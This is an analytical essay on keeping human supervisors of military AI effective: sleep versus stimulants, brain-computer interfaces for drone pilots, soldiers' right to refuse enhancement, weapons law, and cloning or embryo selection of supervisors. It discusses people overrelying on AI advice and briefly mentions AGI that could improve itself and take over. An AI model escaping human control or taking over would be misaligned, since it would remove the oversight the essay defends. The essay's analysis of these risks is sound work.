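Sleep is the obvious alternative to a drug that reduces the effects of fatigue, because it removes the cause. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours. The students became less vigilant and made riskier choices in a dice game, and many of these changes appeared after only 15 to 20 hours. They could still learn from wins but became worse at learning from losses. A supervisor in that state might be slow to notice that the last few recommendations had been wrong.

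According to *Fatigue in Aviation*, a nap before or during a flight is the most useful countermeasure when a full night's sleep is impossible, and stimulants should be a last resort. Naps are usually easier to arrange for people reviewing targets at a headquarters than for pilots. If a headquarters regularly needs modafinil to keep its reviewers awake overnight, it probably has too few reviewers.

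Extra staff would also give each reviewer more time. Two officers on eight-hour shifts would have had less than three minutes for each of the roughly 340 daily targets in Iran, and a third officer would have raised that to more than four. A BCI that removed the button press would have saved the whole team 68 seconds a day. An extra officer needs a salary and perhaps months of training, but unlike an implant, she also provides a second opinion.

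Better displays reduce the time an officer spends finding information, which the time budget left out. She rarely has everything she needs in a form she can read in one second. If she spends two minutes finding the latest image of a building and the date of its database entry, a screen that shows both next to the recommendation saves her 600 times as much time as removing the button press would. It may also change her decision, because seeing that an entry is ten years old gives her a reason to stop. An implant that delivered the same entry faster, without its date, would only lead her to make the mistake sooner.

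Training can improve judgement itself. In the image-search experiment, training helped but stimulation did not. Tentative evidence suggests that feedback teaches people to tell an AI's correct recommendations from its wrong ones, which is the skill a supervisor needs. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, concluded that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil were no more effective at improving healthy people's thinking than sleep, exercise and computer training. The public nevertheless saw the drugs as fundamentally different from the other methods, which may help explain why they attract so much more attention.

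These measures aren't always possible. A ship under attack can't bring in another officer, and a pilot six hours into a flight can't stop to sleep. If someone in that position has already been awake for 17 hours, caffeine or modafinil is a sensible way to stay alert through the night, provided that somebody else decides when she is too tired to continue.

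## Whether enhanced people should supervise weapons

No drug or device yet helps a rested supervisor understand a target faster. If one eventually does, armies will have to decide whether people should use it while supervising weapons. The argument that they should has four steps:

1. People must keep meaningful control over the use of force, so they need enough understanding and time to make real decisions.
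2. AI is becoming too fast for unaided people to do this.
3. An army that slows its AI down to human speed will lose battles to one that doesn't.
4. Therefore armies should enhance the people who supervise the AI.

In *Cyborgs, Neuroweapons, and Network Command*, Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle (2021) argue that neurotechnology can help people use AI in weapons, provided that rules of "cyborg ethics" keep control and responsibility with people. An operator connected in this way could keep applying legal and ethical judgement, which they think would close the responsibility gap. The RAND researchers who ran a wargame with imagined brain-computer interfaces in 2020 predicted that such devices might become the only way for people to keep pace with machines.

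The third step holds for missile defence but much less for attacks on fixed sites. The fourth overlooks other remedies, such as setting limits beforehand or hiring more reviewers. Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, criticise the RAND study for a similar omission. RAND asked experts which BCI abilities would be useful without comparing them with existing equipment, and its scenarios covered only clearing a building of insurgents and evacuating wounded soldiers. Moreno and colleagues think researchers must show that a device is necessary, not just useful, before testing it on healthy people.

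Enhancement may also only postpone the problem. If a device doubles a supervisor's speed and the AI then becomes four times faster, she is further behind than before. Noll's *Weaponising neurotechnology* (2014) argues that properly reviewing each decision would use up the time the technology was meant to save.

### A pilot with five drones

*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) is the most developed reply to the case for enhancement. Several air forces are developing "loyal wingmen", which are armed drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter. Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, envisaged up to five for each jet. The pilot would leave the steering to the drones, but would tell them where to go and what to look for, and could overrule their AI. Enemark imagines that she gives these commands through a brain-computer interface (BCI), which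 also sends the drones' data straight into her brain.

He accepts that this could save lives. If the AI mistook an airliner for an enemy aircraft, a pilot with a BCI might stop the attack sooner, because she wouldn't have to move a hand first.

The gain would be small, though. Skipping a button press saves about 0.2 seconds, in which a missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers 200 metres. Enemark says that controlling a drone by satellite from another continent adds a delay of up to a few seconds, so stationing the pilot near the drones probably saves far more time than implanting a BCI. He concludes that the BCI's benefit doesn't justify the dangers to a pilot if the enemy captures her and to her ability to make her own decisions.

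### If the enemy captures the pilot

Additional Protocol I protects a prisoner from attack as long as she commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Enemark points out that a pilot with an implant might be able to call in a drone strike from captivity without moving. Her captors could reasonably regard her as a continuing threat, and might kill her or cut the implant out. Since they couldn't see who had an implant, they might also kill pilots who had none.

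Enemark limits this objection to cases where the captors have no strong jamming signal, but they may not need one. Neuralink's implant, for example, communicates by Bluetooth with a device close to the user. A pilot with a similar implant would need a relay in her jet or flight suit to reach a drone several kilometres away, and her captors could cut the link by taking the relay. A more powerful transmitter in her head could reach the drone without a relay, but it would need more energy and might heat the surrounding tissue.

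Jamming would do less against an attack already under way. GCSP (2025), a security-policy centre in Geneva, describes evidence from that summer of drones that steer themselves during the final approach to get past electronic countermeasures. If such a drone already had its target, it could continue its attack after the captors cut the link. Killing the pilot wouldn't stop it either, and she could have launched it just as well with an ordinary button.

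A removable headset avoids most of the problem, since captors can take it away as they would a pistol. Enemark accepts this and applies the objection only to surgical implants. However, a headset gets a weaker signal than an implant does.

The danger would be greatest in the first few minutes, when a frightened patrol has a prisoner on the ground and armed drones overhead. Enemark goes too far, however, in suggesting that her captors would still be morally permitted to kill her. If they can make her harmless by removing her equipment, they have no more right to kill her than to kill a prisoner who might be hiding a radio. Cutting out the implant would probably also be illegal, because Additional Protocol I forbids medical procedures that a prisoner's health doesn't require.

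An air force could reduce the risk by programming its drones to ignore a pilot once she has ejected. It would also have to convince the enemy that it had done so, which would be difficult for the same reason that outsiders can't easily check whether a weapon needs human approval. Enemark's first objection is a good reason to prefer removable devices and automatic disconnection, but it doesn't rule out BCIs.

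### When a recommendation feels like a thought

A person can overrule a machine only if they notice that it has proposed something, which is easy when the proposal is on a screen. Enemark argues that if a drone's AI sends its output straight into the pilot's brain, the pilot may come to feel "at one" with it and stop distinguishing its conclusions from her own. Overriding it would then make no sense to her, and the drone would be outside meaningful human control even though a person was connected to it.

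Nobody has tested this, because no existing device can put an AI's recommendation into someone's head. But an experiment reported in 2009 suggests that the worry isn't absurd. Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, in patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients felt a desire to move a part of the body. When the researchers increased the current, some believed they had moved although their muscles had not.

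Stimulation can therefore produce what a person experiences as her own intention. But a desire to move a hand is far simpler than a belief that a building is a barracks, so the experiment shows only that one part of Enemark's scenario is possible.

Other patients have had the opposite experience. Kamienski (2026), in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, mentions people who felt like "a machine" or an "electric doll" during deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for disorders such as Parkinson's disease. They felt detached from their own actions, whereas Enemark fears that the pilot will feel too attached to the AI's actions. Feeling like a doll would be distressing, but it might warn a pilot that an impulse wasn't hers.

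Kamienski himself is more concerned about "closed-loop" devices, which read brain activity, use AI to detect states such as anxiety or overload, and stimulate the brain to correct them. Such a device could influence a decision without recommending anything. He compares it to autocorrect, which sometimes changes the meaning of a message before the writer notices. A soldier might agree to use the device and still not know what it was doing to her at a given moment.

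An officer who feels uneasy about a target, as Stanislav Petrov did about the missile alarm, may have noticed something that she can't yet put into words. If a device detects and suppresses that unease, it may remove the only sign that something is wrong. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, also thinks gut feelings have a place in life-and-death decisions, though she warns against relying on them alone. An army could use a closed-loop device to keep a pilot awake on the flight home but switch it off while she decides whether to attack.

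Kamienski says people can usually feel the effects of stimulants, unlike those of a closed-loop device. That difference may be smaller than he suggests, because the Belgian student pilots were poor judges of their own performance on modafinil.

He also cites work by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave on what they call "cognitive surrender". Participants in their study followed an AI's wrong advice nearly 80% of the time, without using a BCI. West Point cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer in only about 8% of the easier rounds of their experiment. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that people's reliance on AI depends heavily on who they are and whether they can check the answer. To find out whether a BCI makes overreliance worse, researchers would have to give people the same wrong recommendations through a BCI and on a screen, and compare how often people rejected them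 in each case.

A one-way device would avoid Enemark's second danger, because the pilot would read the AI's output on a display and use the BCI only to send commands. But if reading takes her one second and pressing a button takes 0.2 seconds, a one-way device would save only a sixth of the time that a perfect two-way device would. The rest of the saving would come from sending the AI's output directly to her brain, which is what creates the danger.

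### Soldiers who take directions from machines

Military writers often describe the ideal team of people and AI as a centaur, with a human head and a powerful machine body. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argued in 2023 that the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, better describes the future. Computers are improving at the mental parts of fighting faster than robots are improving at the physical parts, so armies may find it efficient to have AI make plans and people carry them out.

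When a squad searches a block of flats, an AI that combines drone footage, radio traffic and building plans may be better than the sergeant at choosing which door to open next, but no robot can yet get through the door as well as her soldiers can. If squads that followed the AI lost fewer soldiers, commanders would find it hard to justify ignoring it.

This would require only an earpiece, not a BCI. Soldiers could also still refuse the instructions they heard, at least while they had time to think and could see something that the AI couldn't.

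Enemark uses the argument to warn that an enhanced supervisor may end up following the AI she is supposed to supervise. Whether she does depends less on her speed than on where she gets her information. If the AI decides which images and facts she sees, thinking faster only lets her agree with it sooner. An army that enhances her speed therefore also needs to give her a source of information that the AI doesn't control.

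### Whether a soldier can refuse

In April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, an F-16 pilot, saw gunfire near Kandahar from a Canadian training exercise at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda camp. A controller told him to hold fire, but Schmidt said he was acting in self-defence and dropped a laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadian soldiers and wounded eight.

Schmidt and his flight leader, Major William Umbach, had both taken the Air Force's dextroamphetamine, known as "go pills". Their lawyers blamed the drug and argued that the Air Force had pressured the pilots to take it. Taking the pills was officially voluntary, but under the Air Force's consent form, if a pilot refused them, a commander could judge the pilot unfit to fly a particular mission.

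A tired pilot who is offered a drug can refuse it, but she may lose the mission, and perhaps later the promotion that depends on flying missions. The Air Force has a reason to ground someone who is too tired to fly safely. It could make her choice freer by offering a nap or a replacement pilot and recording only that she was tired, not whether she refused the drug.

American law gives troops more protection against unapproved drugs. During the 1991 Gulf War, regulators let the Pentagon give troops some drugs without their consent, and roughly 250,000 took pyridostigmine bromide, an unproven protection against nerve gas. Congress later tightened the rules. Now only the president can waive consent for an investigational drug or one that regulators have not approved for its intended use. The waiver must be for a particular operation, and the president must first determine in writing that asking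 for consent is not in the interests of national security. In December 2003 a federal judge temporarily stopped the military's compulsory anthrax vaccination because regulators had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax.

Modafinil for a tired pilot seems to fall under this law, since American regulators have approved the drug for certain sleep disorders but not for keeping healthy people awake. Doctors can still prescribe it to individuals who agree. But once regulators approve a product for a military purpose, the law's protection largely disappears. The Pentagon discharged more than 8,000 service members for refusing Covid-19 vaccination, and President Trump ordered in January 2025 that they be allowed to return. A soldier who refused an approved enhancement might also be discharged.

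In *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?* (2020), Latheef and Henschke discuss whether she would be right to refuse, and consider several reasons for thinking she must accept.

One argument is that a soldier owes it to her future, improved self to accept enhancement. They reject this because she is the same person before and after the enhancement, so she wrongs nobody else by declining.

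A better argument is an analogy with weapons. If two rifles are equally effective and one is much less likely to kill civilians, a soldier ought to use that one even if she prefers the other. By the same reasoning, she ought to accept an enhancement that reliably helps her spare civilians. Latheef and Henschke require the benefit to be more than likely, and they count any side effects against the enhancement. They also restrict the argument to soldiers who make life-and-death decisions and to methods that are neither permanent nor invasive.

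No current drug or device seems to meet those conditions for a rested soldier. Caffeine for a tired soldier comes closest, but the evidence for it is about speed and alertness rather than whether it helps soldiers spare civilians.

Their last argument is that people who enlist agree to obey orders and accept risks. This gives an army some authority, but less over conscripts and recruits who joined because they had few other options. Even volunteers can't have agreed in any meaningful sense to a device that nobody had invented when they signed up.

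Latheef and Henschke also think soldiers need special protection because refusing is difficult when superiors expect agreement and comrades depend on them. They draw a limited parallel with prisoners. Moreno and colleagues reject the idea that soldiers are as vulnerable as prisoners, but they describe research safeguards that address the same pressure. The Pentagon keeps superior officers away while researchers recruit subjects, appoints an independent monitor and lets volunteers leave an experiment. Similar rules would make sense when a device goes into regular use. They are arguably needed more then, because a commander with a mission to complete has a reason to want soldiers to agree.

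Officers seem to support giving soldiers a choice. *Neuroenhancements in the military* (2022), a survey of 332 people on the attitudes of staff officers, found strong support for soldiers' autonomy in decisions. But supporting autonomy in a survey is easier than accepting a refusal the night before an operation.

### Who answers for an enhanced soldier's mistake

No court ruled on whether amphetamines contributed to the bombing at Tarnak Farm. The Air Force dropped the most serious charges. In 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. Umbach received a reprimand and retired.

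The evidence on the drug is ambiguous. Air Force officials said they knew of no earlier accident caused by the pills, while fatigue had contributed to many. Schmidt had also misjudged what he saw, and the pilots said nobody had told them about the exercise. But Schmidt had been told to hold fire, and waiting would have saved four people, so slow reactions were hardly the problem. A device that let him release the bomb faster could only have left less time for someone to stop him.

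Enemark says the Air Force later switched from amphetamines to modafinil because of concerns about judgement and addiction. He cites the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale, who argues that some performance-enhancing drugs might cause dissociation, and that a soldier in that state could commit an atrocity without being fully aware of it.

Criminal law already has rules for a similar problem. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, intoxication can excuse someone if it destroyed her capacity to understand or control what she was doing. The exception is when she became intoxicated voluntarily and knew, or disregarded, the risk that she would commit a crime. A soldier who took a pill under pressure from her commander would therefore have a better defence than one who took it for fun. The defence would still be hard to win, because a drug that makes someone slightly rasher doesn't destroy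 her capacity to understand.

The same considerations should affect blame outside court. If a commander pressed an officer to use a drug or device, knowing how it affected judgement, he bears part of the responsibility for what she did under its influence. If she hid a bad reaction in order to keep flying, she bears more of it. The manufacturer would be to blame for a defect it had concealed.

BCIs make it harder to prove what a pilot intended, because a drone might attack when she hadn't meant it to. She might have considered the attack without deciding on it, or the software might have misread her. Afina wants lawyers to examine how such devices affect the "mental element" of a war crime, meaning what the accused person intended and knew. Investigators could use a log to check which signal the device detected and which command it produced, but not whether the signal was a decision. Requiring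 a separate physical action for every attack would give them much clearer evidence, but would delay each attack by a fraction of a second.

### Implants after discharge

A pilot might serve for ten years after receiving an implant and then live for another fifty. During that time she may need new batteries, software updates or another operation, and the army that chose the device may no longer use it. DARPA has so far avoided the problem by looking for non-surgical devices for able-bodied troops, because it considers surgery too risky for people with no medical need.

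Some civilian patients have already been unable to get failing implants repaired. Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, when more than 350 blind people had received them.

Removal can also do harm. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of seizures and let her live much more freely. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money in 2013. She tried to buy the device and was the last person in the trial to give it up. She later said that she and the device had become one. Her case is therefore also relevant to Enemark's second objection, because a person may come to regard a device as part of herself even when it only gives her warnings.

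An army that gives healthy people implants should let them choose at discharge whether to keep the implants. It might have security reasons to disable the connection to its weapons, but that is different from insisting on brain surgery to remove the implants. Before the first operation, while a soldier can still decline, the army should also promise to pay for her lifelong care. Without that promise, she can't properly judge what she is agreeing to.

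An officer's brain data would also outlast her service. Afina expects BCIs to collect large amounts of data from operations, including soldiers' thought processes and emotions, and says armies could use it for training and investigations. Current devices record much less but could still reveal a good deal. If a recording shows that an officer's brain responded to a target but she didn't approve the strike, a superior might ask her to explain her hesitation, and officers who expected to be questioned would have a reason to stop hesitating.

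Colorado and California extended their consumer-privacy laws to brain data in 2024, but those laws are aimed at companies and would not stop a commander from reading a soldier's recordings. An army could keep the data with its doctors, release it only for accident investigations and delete most of it when the soldier leaves the service.

Hacking is a danger while the device is in use. In 2017 American regulators announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers because a nearby attacker could have changed their settings. Patients had to visit a clinic to get the update. Afina worries that someone who broke into a BCI might damage a soldier's memory or personality, which is well beyond what anyone is known to have done. But merely blocking the signal for "stop" would be enough to cause a disaster, because the drones would carry on while the pilot believed she had called them off.

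Afina says that users must always be able to override the technology. That override should not depend on the BCI, since a fault or an attack could disable both at once. A guarded switch in the cockpit would be slower than a mental command but much harder to hack.

### The law on weapons and the people connected to them

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. It is unclear whether this requirement covers changes to a soldier's body. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews its own weapons.

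Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, argues that the duty does cover a soldier who controls a weapon through an implant. In her view, the soldier isn't a weapon, just as a soldier with a gun fused to their hand would still be a person using a weapon. But unlike a rifle, which works for whoever picks it up, a weapon controlled by an implant works only with the operator's brain. Koecke concludes that the soldier is part of a weapon system, and so of a "means of warfare" that states must review, but also remains a combatant, with a combatant's rights and duties.

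This depends on a broad definition of a weapon system that includes the people needed to operate it. Some official definitions cover only components that directly cause injury or damage, and a state using one of them could exclude the implant. Koecke's broader definition is more sensible, because the way an operator controls a gun affects whom it hits.

She then reviews two hypothetical ways to control a machine gun on an uncrewed vehicle. In the first, the soldier looks through the vehicle's camera and fires by imagining that he is pressing a button. Koecke considers this lawful because the soldier can watch, hesitate and change his mind, as he could with any remote-controlled weapon.

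In the second, the soldier sees a rapid series of images and the gun fires as soon as his brain responds to a target, before he is aware of seeing it. He can leave the system at any time but can't veto a particular shot. She cites a 2017 experiment in which people had to pick out figures carrying guns and spare those without. The median error rate was between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up.

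Koecke concludes that the second system would be unlawful even if an army tested the soldiers who used it. In such a test, soldiers would sort images subconsciously and review them afterwards, and the army would use only soldiers whose quick responses nearly always matched their considered judgement. Koecke takes this defence of the system seriously, but argues that the soldier still can't ensure that each shot meets the rules on distinction and proportionality. She is right to be wary, because the brain's first response to a man with a rifle may well be the same whether he is a combatant or a farmer protecting his goats.

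Her reasoning doesn't extend easily to drugs. A pilot who has taken modafinil flies the same aircraft and drops the same bombs that another pilot could without it. Article 36 also mainly concerns what a weapon does to other people, so even a thorough review might not protect the soldier's health or right to refuse.

| Enhancement | Can the user stop it quickly? | Does Article 36 probably apply? | Main concern |
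|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine or modafinil | No, it wears off over hours | No | Pressure to take it; overconfidence |
| Headset that sorts images for a targeting system | Yes, by taking it off | Yes, if it directly supports an attack | Treating attention as approval |
| Implant that obeys conscious commands | Only if it has a reliable off switch | Yes | Surgery, capture and lifelong care |
| BCI that fires on a subconscious response | Yes, but without a veto over each shot | Yes, and Koecke thinks it would fail | Nobody decides to fire |

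### What governments have said about enhanced soldiers

France has one of the clearest official positions. In December 2020, its defence ethics committee published an opinion on the "augmented soldier" that accepted research into enhancement, partly so that France would not fall behind. The committee opposed genetic enhancement, cognitive enhancements that would undermine a soldier's free will in combat, and anything that would endanger a soldier's return to civilian life. Florence Parly, then the defence minister, said France would rather put a chip in a uniform than under a soldier's skin.

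Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* describes French and Chinese publications from that period as signs that both countries were ready to enhance their troops. For France, this description is incomplete, because the committee also ruled out a great deal. If Enemark is right that a two-way BCI would leave a pilot unable to overrule the AI, the French opinion would count against using one. However, the opinion is advice to a minister, not law.

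NATO's strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement, published in summary in April 2024, includes human agency and informed consent among its principles of responsible use. Those are the right subjects to address, but the strategy does not bind members as a treaty would, and each country still has to decide what consent means for someone under orders.

Like the British and German report on augmentation, many of the documents people quote on this subject are forecasts, not policy. *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019), a report from a US Army research centre, predicted direct links between soldiers' brains and drones. It carries a disclaimer that its findings are not official Army policy.

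The law has not caught up since. In September 2026 Lloyd and Lambert, in *Neurotechnology & the law*, still found difficult questions about combatant status, command responsibility and criminal liability. Directive 3000.09 regulates the weapon and the judgement that people exercise over it, but sets no standard for what an army may do to those people's brains. A government could fill part of that gap without waiting for a treaty, by requiring that no soldier lose a post for refusing an implant and that every enhanced supervisor be able to stop the weapon without using the device.

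## Cloning and genetic selection of decision-makers

A country could try to produce people better suited to supervising AI, rather than enhance the officers it has. It could clone someone who has proved good at the job, select embryos for predicted ability, or edit an embryo's genes. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern describes these methods as copying, ranking and rewriting.

### Who has proposed it

Reproductive cloning produces a child with the same nuclear DNA as a living or dead person. No armed force or serious military writer seems to have proposed cloning the people who operate or supervise weapons. Bradbury (2001), in *BIOETHICS*, recommended a paper by a Major John Donovan on what human cloning would mean for future military forces, but studying the implications of cloning is different from recommending it. In *Human cloning*, a 2014 discussion among American service members, someone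 asked why the military shouldn't clone the "perfect" service member and build a force from the copies. According to The New Atlantis, scientists and science-fiction writers have long imagined copying "persons of attested ability". A few people worried about AI have suggested cloning geniuses to work on making it safe.

Some people advocate genetic selection and editing, mostly for civilians. According to Mother Jones (2026), the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering. Writing as TsviBT (2026), in *New cause area*, he urged donors to fund technology that lets parents choose their children's genes, partly to raise intelligence. He hopes some of these children will grow up to find a way to prevent AI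 from destroying humanity.

Investors in embryo-editing companies include Peter Thiel and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Longreads (2026) says that some investors dream of children who could outsmart the machines those investors also fund. Military authors have written about altering soldiers' genes to improve endurance or intelligence, but this is far from a plan to produce supervisors for AI.

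### How cloning works

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, used a version of the same method on monkeys:

1. They took a small piece of skin from the donor and grew its cells in a dish.
2. They gave females hormones so that many eggs matured at once, and collected the eggs.
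3. They removed the chromosomes from each egg.
4. They fused each egg with one skin cell, which put the donor's nucleus inside it.
5. They used chemicals to make the egg start dividing, as it would after fertilisation.
6. They treated the embryo to help it reset the donor's genes.
7. They moved the embryo into a surrogate mother when it had between two and eight cells.

The sixth step is needed because a skin cell's DNA carries chemical marks that keep some genes on and others off. An embryo has to clear many of these marks to grow a whole body, and cloned embryos often do it badly. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, found that cloned monkey embryos had abnormal patterns of these marks. The placentas of cloned monkeys were also overgrown and calcified.

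To remedy this, they took the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which become the body, and put them inside the outer layer of a normally fertilised embryo, which becomes the placenta. This produced the first surviving rhesus monkey cloned from a body cell. Researchers had already cloned rhesus monkeys in the 1990s, but from the cells of early embryos.

| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Live births | What happened to the infants |
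|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, 2018 | About 80 | 2 | Both healthy when announced |
| Long-tailed macaques, 2019 | 325 | 5 | All alive at 51 to 141 days |
| Rhesus macaques, 2024, standard method | 484 | 1 | Died within 23 hours |
| Rhesus macaques, 2024, replaced outer layer | 11 | 1 | Alive after more than two years |

The last row looks much better than the others, but the researchers transferred only 11 of the 113 cloned embryos they made, and fewer than 1% of the 113 led to a birth. Cloning success rates often depend on which embryos are counted. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* gives Dolly's success rate as 0.36% if unused embryos are included and 3.4% if they are not.

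The 2018 monkeys, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, were cloned from the cells of a fetus. At the time, the researchers could not get the procedure to work with cells from adult macaques, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Broken barrier* (2018). Cloning a proven decision-maker would require adult cells. The donor in 2019 was 16 months old, which Liu and colleagues call a young adult, but that is much younger, in monkey terms, than an experienced colonel. Researchers made human embryos from an adult's cells in 2014, but they did not produce any pregnancies.

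Newer primate work has not made cloning babies practical. Matoba, Kurotaki and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts*, cloned marmoset embryos to obtain stem cells, not infants. The low success rates may improve, though. In 2003 Scientific American reported a study of 716 monkey embryos which concluded that reproductive cloning of primates was unachievable with the techniques of the time. In 2018 researchers reported the birth of two cloned macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua.

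### What the clone would be like

Suppose an army clones an officer with an IQ of 160. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so she is four standard deviations above average. Suppose also that heritability is 0.7, meaning that genetic differences account for 70% of the variation in IQ in the population she comes from. The best guess for her clone is then

expected IQ = 100 + 0.7 × (160 − 100) = 142

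The clone's expected score is lower because people with very high scores usually owe them partly to things other than genes, such as an unusually good school or a lucky day at the test, which the clone can't be expected to share. She could still score well above or below 142. If scores follow a bell curve, she has a 95% chance of scoring between about 121 and 163, and about one chance in 20 of matching or beating the original.

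A score of 142 is still very high, but about one person in 390 reaches it. The American armed forces have roughly 1.3 million people on active duty, so if their scores are spread like everyone else's, more than 3,000 of them already score that high. An army that wants such people to supervise AI could search for them among its existing personnel.

The army would choose a donor for her record of good decisions rather than her IQ, and such a record may depend even more than IQ does on luck and experience. Nobody knows how heritable good targeting judgement is, but if the figure were only 0.3, the clone of a donor four standard deviations above average would be expected to be just 1.2 above average. Stanislav Petrov doubted the missile alarm in 1983 partly because he knew that engineers had rushed the warning system. A clone of Petrov would not know that unless somebody told him, and might choose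 a career outside the military.

Genes don't pass on training or character either. They influence temperament, but they don't carry the memory of a mistaken strike or the habit of phoning someone who knows the place.

### Choosing and editing embryos

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, tests each embryo's DNA and lets the parents choose one. Thousands of genetic variants each slightly affect a trait such as intelligence, so the test adds up their estimated effects into a polygenic score. At least two American companies, Nucleus and Herasight, already sell such tests, according to Live Science (2026).

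The gain depends on how many embryos there are and how well the score predicts. Let n be the number of embryos and r² the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. Siblings differ genetically about half as much, in variance, as unrelated people do, so

expected gain = 15 × √(r² ÷ 2) × (expected best of n draws from a standard bell curve)

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score predicts 5% of the variation | Gain if it predicts 15% |
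|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 IQ points | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.3 |

Published estimates are in a similar range. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the best-scoring of ten embryos would be about 2.5 points above the average of the ten. In 2024 The Guardian reported that the startup Heliospect claimed a gain of more than six points. Not every embryo leads to a birth, which lowers the gain, and scores tend to predict less well within families than in the general population. Children born after this kind of screening are still too young for anyone to check how they perform as adults.

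Selecting from 100 embryos, as in the table, would require many more eggs than women normally produce in a treatment cycle. Those eggs might be grown from stem cells. In June 2026 the company Conception said it had produced early human eggs this way, but they were not mature and clinical trials were still far off (Raj, 2026, *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*). Even ten extra points would be a small change for a country trying to keep up with software, and would be little evidence of whether the person could tell a clinic from a barracks.

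Gene editing could in principle go further, because it isn't limited to variants the parents have. Current projects mostly aim to prevent diseases caused by one faulty gene. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

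Raising intelligence would require many more changes. To use invented numbers, if each edit added 0.2 points and had a 1% chance of causing unintended damage, a gain of ten points would take 50 edits and carry about a 40% chance of damage. This is why success with Tay-Sachs disease would not mean that engineers could produce a better officer.

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, says in Fortune's *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (2025) that scientists "know almost nothing about" selecting for traits such as intelligence and personality. Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, thinks existing genetic data are probably good enough to make a child likely to have a world-class intellect, if the remaining problems with stem cells can be solved. Greely's remark seems too dismissive, since genetic scores do have some predictive power. But Benson-Tilsen assumes that small effects,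 each measured in ordinary people, would still add up when hundreds of them are combined in one child, and no one has tested that.

### A child conceived in 2027

A child conceived in 2027 will turn 18 in about 2046. Four years of officer training would take her to 2050, and she would need perhaps another ten years to gain the experience that made the donor worth copying. These dates assume that the first attempt to clone a human succeeds next year, which it almost certainly wouldn't.

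Anyone who designs a child to supervise AI has to guess what AI will be like when the child is 25, and is likely to guess wrong. In the nine years since the Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, military software has gone from picking out vehicles in drone footage to ranking targets and reportedly drafting legal justifications for strikes. AI forecasting systems went from clearly losing to Metaculus's best human forecasters to a statistical tie with them in about two years.

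Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ* that genetic methods are "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years, but he argues that nobody should be confident it will come so soon. He uses AGI to mean AI with a general intelligence that would let it improve itself and probably take over. Even with a 5% chance of AGI each year, he calculates, finding a lasting solution in 40 years instead of 50 would lower the risk of extinction by about five percentage points. This assumes that AGI would be fatal without such a solution.

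His argument is reasonable for researchers, who can be useful whenever they arrive if the problem is still unsolved, but it doesn't apply to weapons supervisors. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, there would be only a 38% chance that it had not arrived by 2046. Even if it hadn't, the supervisor would have to keep up with the AI of 2046, which will presumably be much faster than today's, while she would still need seconds or minutes to think.

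Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancing adults may take decades, because each experiment on an adult brain could last months or years. That may be true of very large gains in intelligence, but hiring a third reviewer or showing the age of a database entry on the screen takes months at most.

### Whether identical officers would share blind spots

If one outstanding officer were copied many times, the copies might all miss the same things. Suppose three officers each stop half of all false alarms, and any one of them can stop an alarm. Together they would stop seven in eight if they judged independently, but only half, the same as a single officer, if they always agreed.

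Real clones would be somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that identical twins are natural clones, and like twins, clones would have different memories. They would differ slightly more than twins, since they could grow up decades apart and would usually get the small amount of DNA outside the nucleus from different egg donors. But an enemy who found a decoy that fooled one clone would have good reason to try it on the rest, much as an attacker who finds a blind spot in a Go program can use it against every copy.

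There seems to be no direct evidence on whether identical twins make the same mistakes in targeting. Researchers could test this by giving pairs of twins the West Point aircraft task with the same wrong advice. If identical twins followed the same wrong recommendations much more often than fraternal twins, genes would probably be part of the reason. If the rates were similar, shared training would be the greater worry, which already affects unrelated officers who attended the same academy and use the same software.

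Similarity would also make it less likely that any officer refuses an order. A ruler who needs 20 unrelated officers for a massacre will probably meet at least one refusal, even if each has only a 10% chance of refusing. If 20 clones always made the same choice, the chance of any refusal would be 10%. A ruler could lower it further by choosing an obedient donor.

### A child made for a job

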